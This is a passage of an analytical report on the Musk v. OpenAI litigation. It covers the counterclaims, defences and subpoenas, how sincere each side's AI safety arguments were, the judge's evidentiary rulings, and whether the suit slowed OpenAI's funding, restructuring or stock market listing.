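The offer came up again before and during the 2026 trial, although the jury was not deciding the counterclaims. Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence about it as irrelevant and prejudicial. In her pretrial order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California kept the evidence available but warned against a "mini-trial" about xAI. On 30 April, according to AI Law Wiki, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during cross-examination, which allowed the offer to be discussed. Gonzalez Rogers paused the trial to ask them about it.

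She later criticised Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, for drawing out testimony on the offer that she called a "waste of time". When he was slow to admit that he had directed the questions, she told him not to "throw young lawyers under the bus". The wiki misdates Musk's first lawsuit, but it relies on Law360's courtroom reporting for this episode.

The counterclaims are still pending, and no court has decided whether the offer was genuine.

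### Unclean hands

OpenAI could also use Musk's conduct against him through the unclean-hands defence. The plaintiff's misconduct must concern the matter they are suing over, but the lawsuit doesn't have to be baseless, so the defence is easier to raise than a claim that the lawsuit is a sham. It could have defeated Musk even if OpenAI had broken a charitable trust.

OpenAI's first version of the defence was a single sentence. By the summer of 2025 it had pleaded 55 defences, and Musk asked the judge to strike them all. In a two-page order, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) complained of "the parties' gamesmanship" and struck 16. According to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025), these included unclean hands and the defence that Musk had sued too late. Both had returned by the time of the trial, which OpenAI won on the ground that Musk had sued too late. Judges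 often let a defendant restate a defence that lacked detail.

At trial, OpenAI pointed to Musk's efforts to hire away its staff and argued that he had done the same things he was criticising, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The jury never considered the defence.

The hiring argument is strongest for 2017, when Musk was a director of the charity and owed it his loyalty. OpenAI alleges that he had its engineers work temporarily at Tesla, where they passed on what they knew, and that he then hired one of them. Recruiting researchers for xAI in 2023 was ordinary competition, since he had left the board five years earlier and California gives employees wide freedom to change jobs. Musk also admitted in court that xAI had "partly" trained its models on the output of OpenAI's, a technique called distillation. That may have been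 unfair to OpenAI, but it had little to do with the terms of his gifts.

Musk's change of remedies in April 2026 also made the defence less attractive. A judge could comfortably have refused to award him $134 billion for himself because of his conduct, but refusing money meant for the charity would have punished the public for that conduct.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has faced a similar accusation about its own use of the case. During 2025 its lawyers served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. In October, NBC News counted at least seven recipients, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI; Encode, a small AI policy group; and the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Lawyers in a federal case can issue subpoenas without a judge's approval,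 but if a recipient objects, they must ask a judge to enforce the subpoena.

Kwon explained the subpoenas in a series of posts on X. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, and Kwon wrote that it had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. The question was legitimate because OpenAI's counterclaims alleged a coordinated campaign, and a judge would want to know if one party was secretly paying for a supposedly independent brief. Musk had also given the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015.

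The recipients objected mainly to how much else OpenAI had asked for. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It also asked about SB 53, the safety bill that Encode was sponsoring and the legislature was then considering. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, and he refused to hand over the documents.

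Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk was funding him, he would have answered "man, I wish". He said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. Weissman of Public Citizen told NBC News the subpoenas were meant to intimidate.

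The sham test doesn't fit these subpoenas well, because OpenAI was defending itself in a real lawsuit. Federal rules require lawyers to avoid imposing an undue burden on people outside the case, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) that the First Amendment can protect a political campaign's internal messages from an opponent's discovery requests. By those standards, OpenAI could fairly ask about Musk's money but not about SB 53, since a bill on safety disclosure has no obvious bearing on the conditions Musk attached to his gifts in 2016.

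Commercial lawyers routinely ask for too much and expect to bargain, so the breadth of the demands doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. But a group with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer before it can bargain, and it bears that cost even if OpenAI never gets a document. OpenAI does not appear to have shown publicly that Musk was paying Encode or the Midas Project. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded to Calvin's account on X, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

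## Were the safety arguments sincere?

OpenAI's lawyers sent those subpoenas because they suspected that a competitor was behind some critics' safety arguments. At the trial, each side accused the other of using concern for humanity to hide a desire for money and control. Nobody can observe motives directly, but some evidence about them is harder to fake.

### How to judge a motive

Four questions help to separate a sincere safety argument from a strategic one.

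| Question | What it can expose | Why it isn't conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person hold the view before having a competitor to hurt? | An argument invented for the lawsuit | An old belief can become useful later |
| Does the person's own company live up to it? | A standard meant only for other people | People fall short of standards they believe in |
| Would the person accept a remedy that brings no private gain? | A claim made for the money | Weakening a rival can be worth more than damages |
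| Does the view stay the same when the person's interests change? | An argument that follows the money | People also change their minds for good reasons |

Someone may honestly fear a technology and also want a competitor to fail, so it often helps to ask whether they would have done the same thing without the commercial motive. A person can also sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone without believing that a for-profit company can't build it safely. Musk's lawsuit depended mostly on the second belief.

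The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic account of how moral and commercial motives combine in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While working for a federal office that reviewed proposed regulations, he found that companies sometimes wanted to keep costly rules because the rules protected them from competition. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they got the closed shops' customers.

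Yandle later called his own theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, and it has limits here. It explains how a law attracts enough support to pass, but a judge doesn't need a coalition to decide a case, so the theory fits the campaign before the attorneys general better than it fits Musk's suit. Yandle's two groups are also different people, while Musk could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. But here too, the bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists are lying or that the law is a bad one.

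### Musk before xAI

Musk feared AI long before he competed with OpenAI. In 2014 he compared developing it to "summoning the demon", and he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute months before OpenAI existed. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he told the jury that OpenAI would not exist if Google co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of AI that might be sentient. He also said he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, asked whether anybody else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. That was a fair challenge to Musk's account of the meeting, but his earlier warnings were public and don't depend on his memory.

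Musk's donations are also good evidence that he was sincere. He gave OpenAI about $38 million and received no shares in return. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reported that he repeatedly told the jury he could have founded OpenAI as a company, like his others, and had "deliberately" chosen a charity for the public good. In its counterclaims, OpenAI says he had pledged $1 billion, though the 2015 launch announcement attributed that sum to several backers together. Even if he gave far less than he promised, someone who only wanted to profit from AI had easier ways to do so in 2015.

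Musk's aims in 2017 are less clear. According to Time, he originally worried about powerful AI in the hands of Google and other billionaires. Someone with that worry might want a charity that nobody owns, or might want control himself. The founders argued over whether Musk would have "unilateral control" of any company they set up to fund the nonprofit, according to trial evidence described by Law360. Brockman recalled a meeting at which Musk first seemed open to having Altman as chief executive and then said that "people needed to know he was in charge". Altman testified that Musk wanted his control to pass to his children when he died, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

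Altman and Brockman were defendants, so their recollections need support from other sources. Some comes from documents. According to FindLaw's text of the January 2026 ruling, Musk proposed in February 2018 that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk's own testimony adds more. According to Daily Journal's summary, he said he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it. It is odd for someone who objects to anyone owning the work to complain about his share.

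The same ruling contains evidence in Musk's favour. He insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", which fits his email demanding a commitment to the nonprofit. The Tesla proposal could also mean that Tesla would fund a charity, although OpenAI reads it as a plan to make the laboratory part of a business.

Wanting control doesn't show that Musk's fear of AI was insincere. Somebody who thinks AI could end humanity, and who trusts himself more than anyone else, would naturally want to be in charge of it. But wanting control is hard to reconcile with a belief that profit itself makes AI unsafe. Savitt built his cross-examination on this tension. According to Axios, he didn't dispute Musk's fear of AI but implied, over hours of questions, that it grew whenever somebody else was in charge.

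Musk's best evidence on the mission itself is his September 2020 complaint that Microsoft had captured OpenAI. He made it more than two years before he founded xAI, so he can't have invented the grievance to help that company. But Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment, and Musk sued only after ChatGPT had succeeded and he had a competing product to sell.

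### Musk as a competitor

In March 2023 Musk publicly backed a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4, days after quietly incorporating xAI. OpenAI began as a "counterpoint" to Google, so if Musk thought OpenAI had become dangerous too, he might reasonably have started xAI as a counterpoint to OpenAI.

Musk's testimony made that defence difficult. According to Axios, he told the jury that AI might kill "us all" if people who hoped to profit from it were in charge, and that its builders should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He then acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. He avoided explaining further because SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was about to list its shares, and securities rules limit what a company may say at that stage. Outside the jury's hearing, Gonzalez Rogers called the trial a "gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about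 the risks of a for-profit AI company while building one.

xAI began as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024, the year in which Musk first sued OpenAI. The change probably had little legal effect, because a PBC's directors have wide freedom to favour profit. But keeping the status would also have cost xAI very little, and that makes the decision to drop it more telling.

xAI's safety record is poor. Its Grok chatbot has posted racist messages, made sexual images of adults without their consent and generated explicit images of children, according to Axios, which noted that nobody had mentioned any of this to the jury by 30 April. Savitt only hinted at it by suggesting that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading something racist doesn't make the reader racist. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for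 the document in which a developer reports a model's risks and test results, Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes such documents for its own models, so either he was joking or he didn't know much about them.

Musk says he fears human extinction, and someone could care a great deal about machines escaping human control and very little about offensive chatbots. But a company that can't stop its chatbot from producing images of child abuse has given no reason to think it would control something far more capable. OpenAI was poorly placed to make this argument because it faced a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide.

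Musk's position on regulation has also shifted. In August 2024 he publicly supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed. It was one of the few times he backed a rule that would have bound his own company, xAI. During the trial, however, OpenAI's lawyers questioned him about his opposition to state regulation of AI, according to AI Law Wiki. He may have come to agree with many people in the industry that only federal rules make sense, but he also had more to lose from state rules by 2026 than in 2024.

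On 30 April 2026 Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk said that "generally all the AI companies" did so. When pressed, he answered "partly", and added that it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". The admission is embarrassing because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models from its output, and xAI was accusing OpenAI at the time of taking xAI's secrets. It is much weaker evidence about whether his safety arguments were sincere. Somebody who wanted OpenAI's technology to be open might see nothing wrong in learning from it. But distillation helps a company that is behind catch up faster, which is hard to reconcile with asking everybody to slow down.

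Fortune reported that Musk eventually asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. But he made the request less than three weeks before the trial, and in it he also sought to remove the two people running his main competitor. His $97.4 billion offer for the charity's assets doesn't show sincerity either, since it was either a tactic or a real attempt by Musk, xAI and other investors to buy the charity's work.

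SpaceX later joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a public promise to "pace the frontier". The promise is weak evidence that any of them was sincere, since a company that slows down together with its competitors doesn't fall behind them.

### OpenAI's leaders and Meta

Altman rejected the accusation that he had stolen a charity. "It feels difficult to even wrap my head around that framing," he testified. He argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

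This argument predates the trial. The founders were already worried about money in 2017, and the capped-profit structure of 2019 was a reasonable response. The claim that it was the only option is weaker. The Not For Private Gain campaigners pointed out that a charity meant to ensure a good outcome could have kept control and built more slowly. A need for capital also doesn't explain why Brockman came to hold a $30 billion stake, or why he asked himself in his 2017 notes what would take him to his first billion.

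OpenAI oversimplifies the history of its mission. It states in its counterclaims that it has had "one mission" since 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity, but its original certificate of incorporation didn't mention AGI, and OpenAI dropped that certificate's commitment to open source in 2020. Its conduct is mixed evidence of its sincerity. By its chairman's account, the safety committee has delayed some models, but OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI abandoned it only while two attorneys general were reviewing it.

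Musk's lawyers concentrated on Altman's honesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that he had deceived senior colleagues and sown distrust among them, though she had still wanted him to stay as chief executive. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about his truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Murati, Toner and McCauley had worked closely with him and were not xAI employees, so their testimony deserves weight. But it concerns how he treated his colleagues, and he could have been evasive with them while still believing in the mission.

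Altman's investments raise a more specific doubt. Musk's lawyers showed that Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the fusion energy business Helion and the chip maker Cerebras, which have made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. So he can gain from OpenAI's growth even where he owns none of its shares. His conviction is therefore weak evidence for his argument for growth, though the argument may still be right.

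Meta is easier to assess because it hardly made a safety argument. Its letter to California was largely about unfair competition, though PhoneArena's *Nonprofit group Encode now supports Musk's efforts to stop OpenAI* makes Meta look like Encode's ally by mentioning their support for blocking the conversion together. Meta asked for nothing that would have restricted its own work, and it fits Yandle's bootlegger almost perfectly, except that it stated its commercial concern openly.

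### Critics with no rival company

Three groups that supported all or part of Musk's case had no competing product. Two of them filed amicus ("friend of the court") briefs, in which someone who is not a party to the case offers the judge information or argument.

Encode filed first, on 29 December 2024, in support of Musk's request to block the conversion. Encode (2024) argued that the restructuring would undermine OpenAI's commitment to put public safety first, and announced that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, supported its position. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) described the group as youth-led and cited its work on SB 1047 as a reason for the judge to consider its views. Its president, Sneha Revanur, accused OpenAI of planning to "internalize the profits but externalize the consequences to all of humanity".

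The best evidence that Encode was sincere is that it later sponsored SB 53, the safety law that now applies to xAI as well as OpenAI. If Encode had been a front for Musk, it would have had no reason to seek rules for his company.

The second brief came from 12 people who had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed it for them on 11 April 2025. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. One of them called Altman a "person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising the company.

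OpenAI replied that some of the 12 now worked at Anthropic, a competitor. That is a fair objection to those individuals, but it doesn't apply to the others. Any of them who still held OpenAI shares was also opposing a plan that would probably have raised the value of those shares. Fortune reported that within two weeks several of them, including Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, had signed the Not For Private Gain letter to the attorneys general. If they had wanted only to help Musk win, they would have had little reason to appeal separately to officials he didn't control.

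Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the former employees' brief because she did not find it helpful. She had accepted briefs from Encode and Delaware's attorney general while deciding whether to block the conversion. The former employees filed after she had made that decision, so her refusal probably had more to do with timing than with their credibility.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had studied AI for nearly 50 years when he testified for Musk, whose lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour. Expert witnesses are normally paid, and Russell held his views long before he was paid to testify. He had warned about uncontrolled AI in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and he backed Encode's brief in 2024. He told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would gain a very large and growing lead, and that the "winner take all" race was itself a threat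 to humanity. That criticism applies to xAI as much as to OpenAI, and a witness who was simply serving his client might have left it out.

### Why the jury did not hear about extinction

Before the trial, OpenAI tried to exclude all of Stuart Russell's evidence. The March 2026 pretrial order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists his four opinions. He planned to testify that AI is powerful, that it carries serious risks without more research on controlling it, that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks, and that the results could be catastrophic. Judge Gonzalez Rogers admitted the first three because they could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI objected that Russell had not examined its safety practices, but she did not think he needed to.

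The judge excluded Stuart Russell's opinion about catastrophe for two reasons. First, he relied on other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and an expert may not merely repeat statements that the other side can't question. OpenAI's lawyer had told her that the estimate was 1 to 3 per cent a year for ten years, Local News Matters reported, which adds up to roughly 10 to 26 per cent over the decade. Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell did not adopt the figures as his own. Second, she thought the numbers would unfairly prejudice the jury. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that jurors might worry about themselves and their families, and frightened jurors might punish OpenAI for the danger of AI in general.

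Musk's lawyers tried again during the trial. "We all could die as a result of artificial intelligence," Molo told the judge on 30 April, according to TechRadar. The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." By then, Musk had already told the jury some of his fears. Jurors also sent in questions about AI safety, but she refused to let the lawyers answer them.

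The ruling was right on the law, because the size of the extinction risk has no bearing on what conditions Musk attached to his gifts. But the ruling left the trial with little evidence about how either company handles dangerous models, which would have been the best test of both men's claims.

The judge did not need to decide whether Musk was sincere about safety either. The claimant's reasons for suing are not part of the definition of a charitable trust or the rules on a settlor's standing. This makes sense because the trust exists for the public. The public needs misused charitable money back even if the person who reports the trustees hates them and sells a competing product.

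The law considers what a donor intended when he gave, so evidence of his motives can matter indirectly. Musk was ready to attach OpenAI to Tesla in 2018, which makes it less likely that he made its nonprofit status a condition of his gifts in 2016. His interests also bore on whether the jurors should trust his account. Fortune (2025) reported that Gonzalez Rogers called that account "plausible" in February 2025 and thought it needed testing on the witness stand. By May 2026 she was saying that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026).

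### Person by person

Encode, Stuart Russell and the former employees who did not join a competitor almost certainly meant what they argued. They asked every company for the same restraint and had little to gain. The former employees who moved to Anthropic were probably sincere too, since they chose a company that promises caution, but a sceptic can fairly discount their evidence.

Musk almost certainly does fear AI, and he probably did resent OpenAI's turn towards Microsoft in 2020. He probably doesn't think AI is unsafe in the hands of every for-profit company, because he owns one and tried to gain control of another. He probably would not have spent more than two years in court over OpenAI's mission if he hadn't had xAI, though nobody can test that.

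Brockman's motives are the easiest of the defendants' to judge, because he wrote his notes for himself. He very likely believed in the mission, wanted to be rich, and knew in 2017 that the two might conflict. Altman probably believes that OpenAI needed enormous amounts of capital. There is much less reason to think he valued the nonprofit's power over him, since it once dismissed him and he later backed a plan to end its control.

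Meta's commercial interest is enough to explain its letter, and nothing in its conduct towards OpenAI points to a concern for safety.

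## Did the litigation slow OpenAI or help its rivals?

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in January 2025 that she hoped Musk would not "keep resorting to using law and lawfare to compete", Fortune (2025) reported. Whatever Musk intended, a lawsuit can help a plaintiff compete even if the plaintiff loses, provided the case itself does the defendant enough harm.

### Raising a rival's costs

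In the traditional account of predatory competition, a company sells at a loss until its rival leaves the market, which is expensive and may fail. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a different strategy, in which a company makes its rivals' business more expensive to run. *Raising rivals' fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) explains that this threat is more credible because the company can profit straight away, even if the rival stays in the market. Oliver Williamson's 1968 study of the coal dispute behind *Pennington* describes an early example, in which a higher wage hurt small mines more than large ones.

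Lawsuits fit the basic model imperfectly. Higher wages make every extra ton of coal more expensive, so the small mines must raise their prices or dig less. A legal bill is mostly a fixed cost, roughly the same whether OpenAI has a million users or a billion, so it gives OpenAI no reason to charge more. It hurts OpenAI mainly by using up money and attention that would have gone elsewhere. The cost of capital matters far more to an AI developer than lawyers' fees, because computing power costs tens of billions of dollars.

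Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, applied the theory to antitrust law. In a shorter version of the paper, they proposed asking whether the conduct significantly raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether this lets the company raise its own prices. It would be hard to show that the litigation lets xAI raise its prices, because customers who left OpenAI could go to Google or Anthropic instead.

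A lawsuit can hurt a rival even if the plaintiff doesn't win. It can delay the rival's plans, add to its legal bills, make its documents public, and lead investors, staff and customers to doubt its future.

### Delay and the SoftBank deadline

OpenAI was most vulnerable to delay in 2025, because its investors had set deadlines for the restructuring. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out the largest deal, in which SoftBank and its co-investors would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI had not completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances early 2026. The waterfall is the order in which investors and the nonprofit share the profits. A few months' delay could have cost OpenAI $20 billion, though Fortune (2025)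 reported that the company could look for other investors to fill the gap.

Musk's suit did not delay SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction on 4 March 2025, and SoftBank signed the investment deal on 31 March. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October, two months before the deal's deadline. According to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank paid the rest of its share on 26 December, and the co-investors put in $11 billion instead of the planned $10 billion.

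The companies' own documents support all of this, and they don't show SoftBank's terms getting worse. They can't establish whether investors would have offered better terms if Musk had never sued. But OpenAI said in its counterclaims that the investors' conditions were due to its unusual capital structure, not to Musk.

Musk's case was also badly timed to block the deal. After he failed to get an injunction, his next real chance to stop it was the trial, which began four months after SoftBank's main deadline. The attorneys general could have sued earlier. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, which it still lacked in May 2025, according to NBC DFW.

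### Who changed OpenAI's plan?

OpenAI made its biggest concession in May 2025, when it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. A press account, *OpenAI Maintains Nonprofit Control in Revised Restructuring Plan*, credited pressure from civic leaders, former employees and Musk, while Jennings's office credited the two attorneys general.

The order of events suggests that the attorneys general influenced OpenAI's concession more than Musk's suit did. Musk had lost his bid for an injunction two months before the concession, so the immediate pressure from the court had eased. The concession did not end his suit, but it helped OpenAI reach the agreements that let the deal close. The most damaging evidence from the suit, Brockman's private notes, became public only in January 2026.

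Musk's suit may still have contributed to OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. After Gonzalez Rogers warned in March about the harm of an unlawful conversion, OpenAI's lawyers had to consider that she might later undo one, which was less likely if the nonprofit stayed in control. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has published evidence that the risk influenced the board. Musk may also have drawn Bonta's attention to OpenAI, since Bonta's investigation began around the time of the first suit, but Public Citizen had complained to Bonta before Musk sued.

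With this concession, OpenAI could also satisfy the attorneys general without losing SoftBank, its main investor. SoftBank's condition concerned how OpenAI divided its profits, not who controlled it. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that "nothing has really changed", and Altman told reporters that the new structure was "well over the bar" for raising money, according to Fortune (2025).

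The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit for the return of nonprofit control to OpenAI's plan. Drafts of the plan from February to May 2025 would be the best way to check. Musk would deserve more of the credit if nonprofit control reappeared in them just after the March ruling, and the attorneys general would if it reappeared after a meeting with Bonta's or Jennings's staff. Board minutes and any letter in which either office threatened to sue would also help.

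It is even harder to say who raised the value of the nonprofit's stake, which rose from a proposed $30 billion, or 19 per cent of the company, in January 2025 to $130 billion, or 26 per cent, in October. Most of the increase came from OpenAI's growth, since 19 per cent of the company would have been worth about $95 billion by October. The other $35 billion came from the larger percentage. Musk's $97.4 billion offer may have helped to secure that larger percentage, but the attorneys general and the campaigners may have helped too.

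### Investors' doubts

OpenAI's value rose throughout the litigation.

| Date | OpenAI's value | State of Musk's mission suit |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | Musk had sued again in federal court |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | Judge had just refused an injunction |
| January 2026 | About $500 billion | Judge sent the case to trial |
| February 2026 | $730 billion, before new investment | Trial two months away |
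| May 2026 | $852 billion, including new investment | Jury found the claims too late |

OpenAI worried about what investors would think. In January 2026 it warned its investors and banks that Musk would probably make exaggerated claims as the trial approached, Storyboard18 reported. The next month it announced $110 billion in new investment, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. The risk document for that round described three suits by Musk or xAI, Newsfilter reported. By late March, a month before the trial, the total had passed $120 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026).

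This rules out a collapse in investors' confidence, but not a smaller effect. AI companies were booming, and OpenAI might have been worth more without the suit. Anthropic, which Musk had not sued over its mission, overtook OpenAI in late May 2026 with a valuation of $965 billion, according to *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. But OpenAI had problems besides the suit. Fortune (2026) reported that it had missed some internal targets for revenue and user growth, and that several important executives had left or stepped back.

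OpenAI has not put a figure on its losses. In its counterclaims, it asks for damages "in an amount to be proven at trial" and says that investors, partners and employees recognise Musk's claims as meritless. This is in tension with its claim that he disrupted its relationships with them. OpenAI also alleges that he privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, its data centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle. If he did, he had little success with SoftBank, which agreed to its $40 billion deal about two months later.

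### The stock market listing

The timing of OpenAI's planned listing is the best support for the view that the suit held the company back. Three days after the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to file for an IPO within days or weeks and list in the autumn. Kat Liu, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, told Reuters that the verdict had "removed a major obstacle" and probably gave OpenAI the confidence to move faster, according to Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI preparing to file for IPO within days*. OpenAI filed confidentially in early June.

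Liu's explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had another reason to hurry. Anthropic had filed on 1 June to go public, and SpaceX was preparing a listing to raise more than $75 billion. Before the trial, OpenAI had already been preparing to list as early as 2026.

After that, OpenAI's listing was delayed further even though Musk had lost. By the end of June, OpenAI was considering a delay to 2027 while Altman held out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported the delay alongside growing public fear of AI. By December OpenAI had also cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors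 were less interested than it had expected, EconoTimes reported.

If Musk's suit delayed the listing at all, it probably did so by weeks or a few months in the spring of 2026. The later, longer delay had other causes.

### Legal bills

Neither side seems to have published what *Musk v. Altman* cost. OpenAI's fee requests in two other cases give a rough idea. It asked for more than $9.8 million in fees and costs after winning a trademark case against a company called Open Artificial Intelligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks $9.8 Million in Legal Fees After Trademark Victory* (2025). It asked for just over $1 million for xAI's trade secret suit, which never reached trial.

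Musk's mission suit was a bigger case than either, involving several law firms, months of depositions and three weeks of trial. OpenAI's legal bill could easily have been tens of millions of dollars, but that is a guess. Even $100 million would have been less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. The same bill could ruin a small nonprofit, so running up a rival's legal costs would work much better against a charity that had not already become a giant business.

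The demands on executives' time are harder to measure. OpenAI says that the takeover offer alone required senior staff to brief the board. Altman and Brockman also had to prepare for depositions and testify at trial while running the company.

### What became public

Disclosure harmed OpenAI more visibly than delay or expense did. In January 2026 the journalist Alex Heath read thousands of pages of newly unsealed evidence (Heath, 2026). OpenAI responded to the publication of Brockman's notes with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which accused Musk of cherry-picking them. At trial, five witnesses described Altman as dishonest, and he admitted he had "told the occasional lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that so much "dirty laundry" might hurt both sides' reputations.

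Critics and officials have made only limited public use of the trial evidence. EyesOnOpenAI cited the testimony when it asked Bonta to reopen his agreement, but he has not. Ten attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings after the trial drew attention to his investments, though they may have relied on earlier press reports. The Paypers reports that Florida has also filed a complaint against OpenAI, but nothing public connects it to the trial evidence. Bonta's November 2026 suit concerns safety failures that came to light after the verdict.

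The disclosures also helped OpenAI in one respect, by putting Kolter's account of the safety committee's work on record.

Discovery could have helped a competitor most by revealing technical secrets. OpenAI says Musk tried and failed to get its source code through the legal system. Courts usually restrict who may see such material, and there is no public evidence that xAI learned anything useful about OpenAI's models from the case.

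There is also no good evidence that the suit drove away customers or staff. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users shortly before the trial. Some executives left OpenAI during the litigation, but they could have left for many reasons. A trade secret suit can frighten employees more directly, because their former employer may sue them too. OpenAI has accused xAI of filing its trade secret case to discourage staff from changing jobs, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026), but no court has accepted that accusation.

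### The cost to Musk and xAI

The litigation also hurt Musk. He spent what Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) called "three grueling days" on the stand and sometimes lost his temper. Savitt asked him repeatedly whether he had given OpenAI the $1 billion he had promised, and Musk avoided the question until the judge told him to answer, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. In 2023 he had claimed on X to have donated $100 million, more than two and a half times what the judge later found he had given. He missed the closing arguments because he was in Beijing with President Trump, and OpenAI's lawyers pointed this out to the jury.

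The litigation also exposed practices at Musk's companies. He admitted under oath that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and in the Texas case xAI's former finance chief described its routine use of disappearing messages. The verdict was Musk's second major court defeat in less than two months. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, was still planning one of the largest stock market listings in history.

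Jeremy Kahn, a Fortune journalist whom Goldman quoted, had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point" and that Musk would settle at the last minute. Two days before the trial, Musk did ask Brockman about settling. But according to a court filing, when Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, Musk refused, and he later testified. A plaintiff who wanted only to burden a competitor could have dropped the case and avoided cross-examination.

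The suit was also an inefficient way to help xAI, because Musk had to pay for it himself, while any harm to OpenAI would have helped all its competitors. Anthropic, which spent nothing on the case, was in the best position to benefit. It overtook OpenAI in value and went public first.
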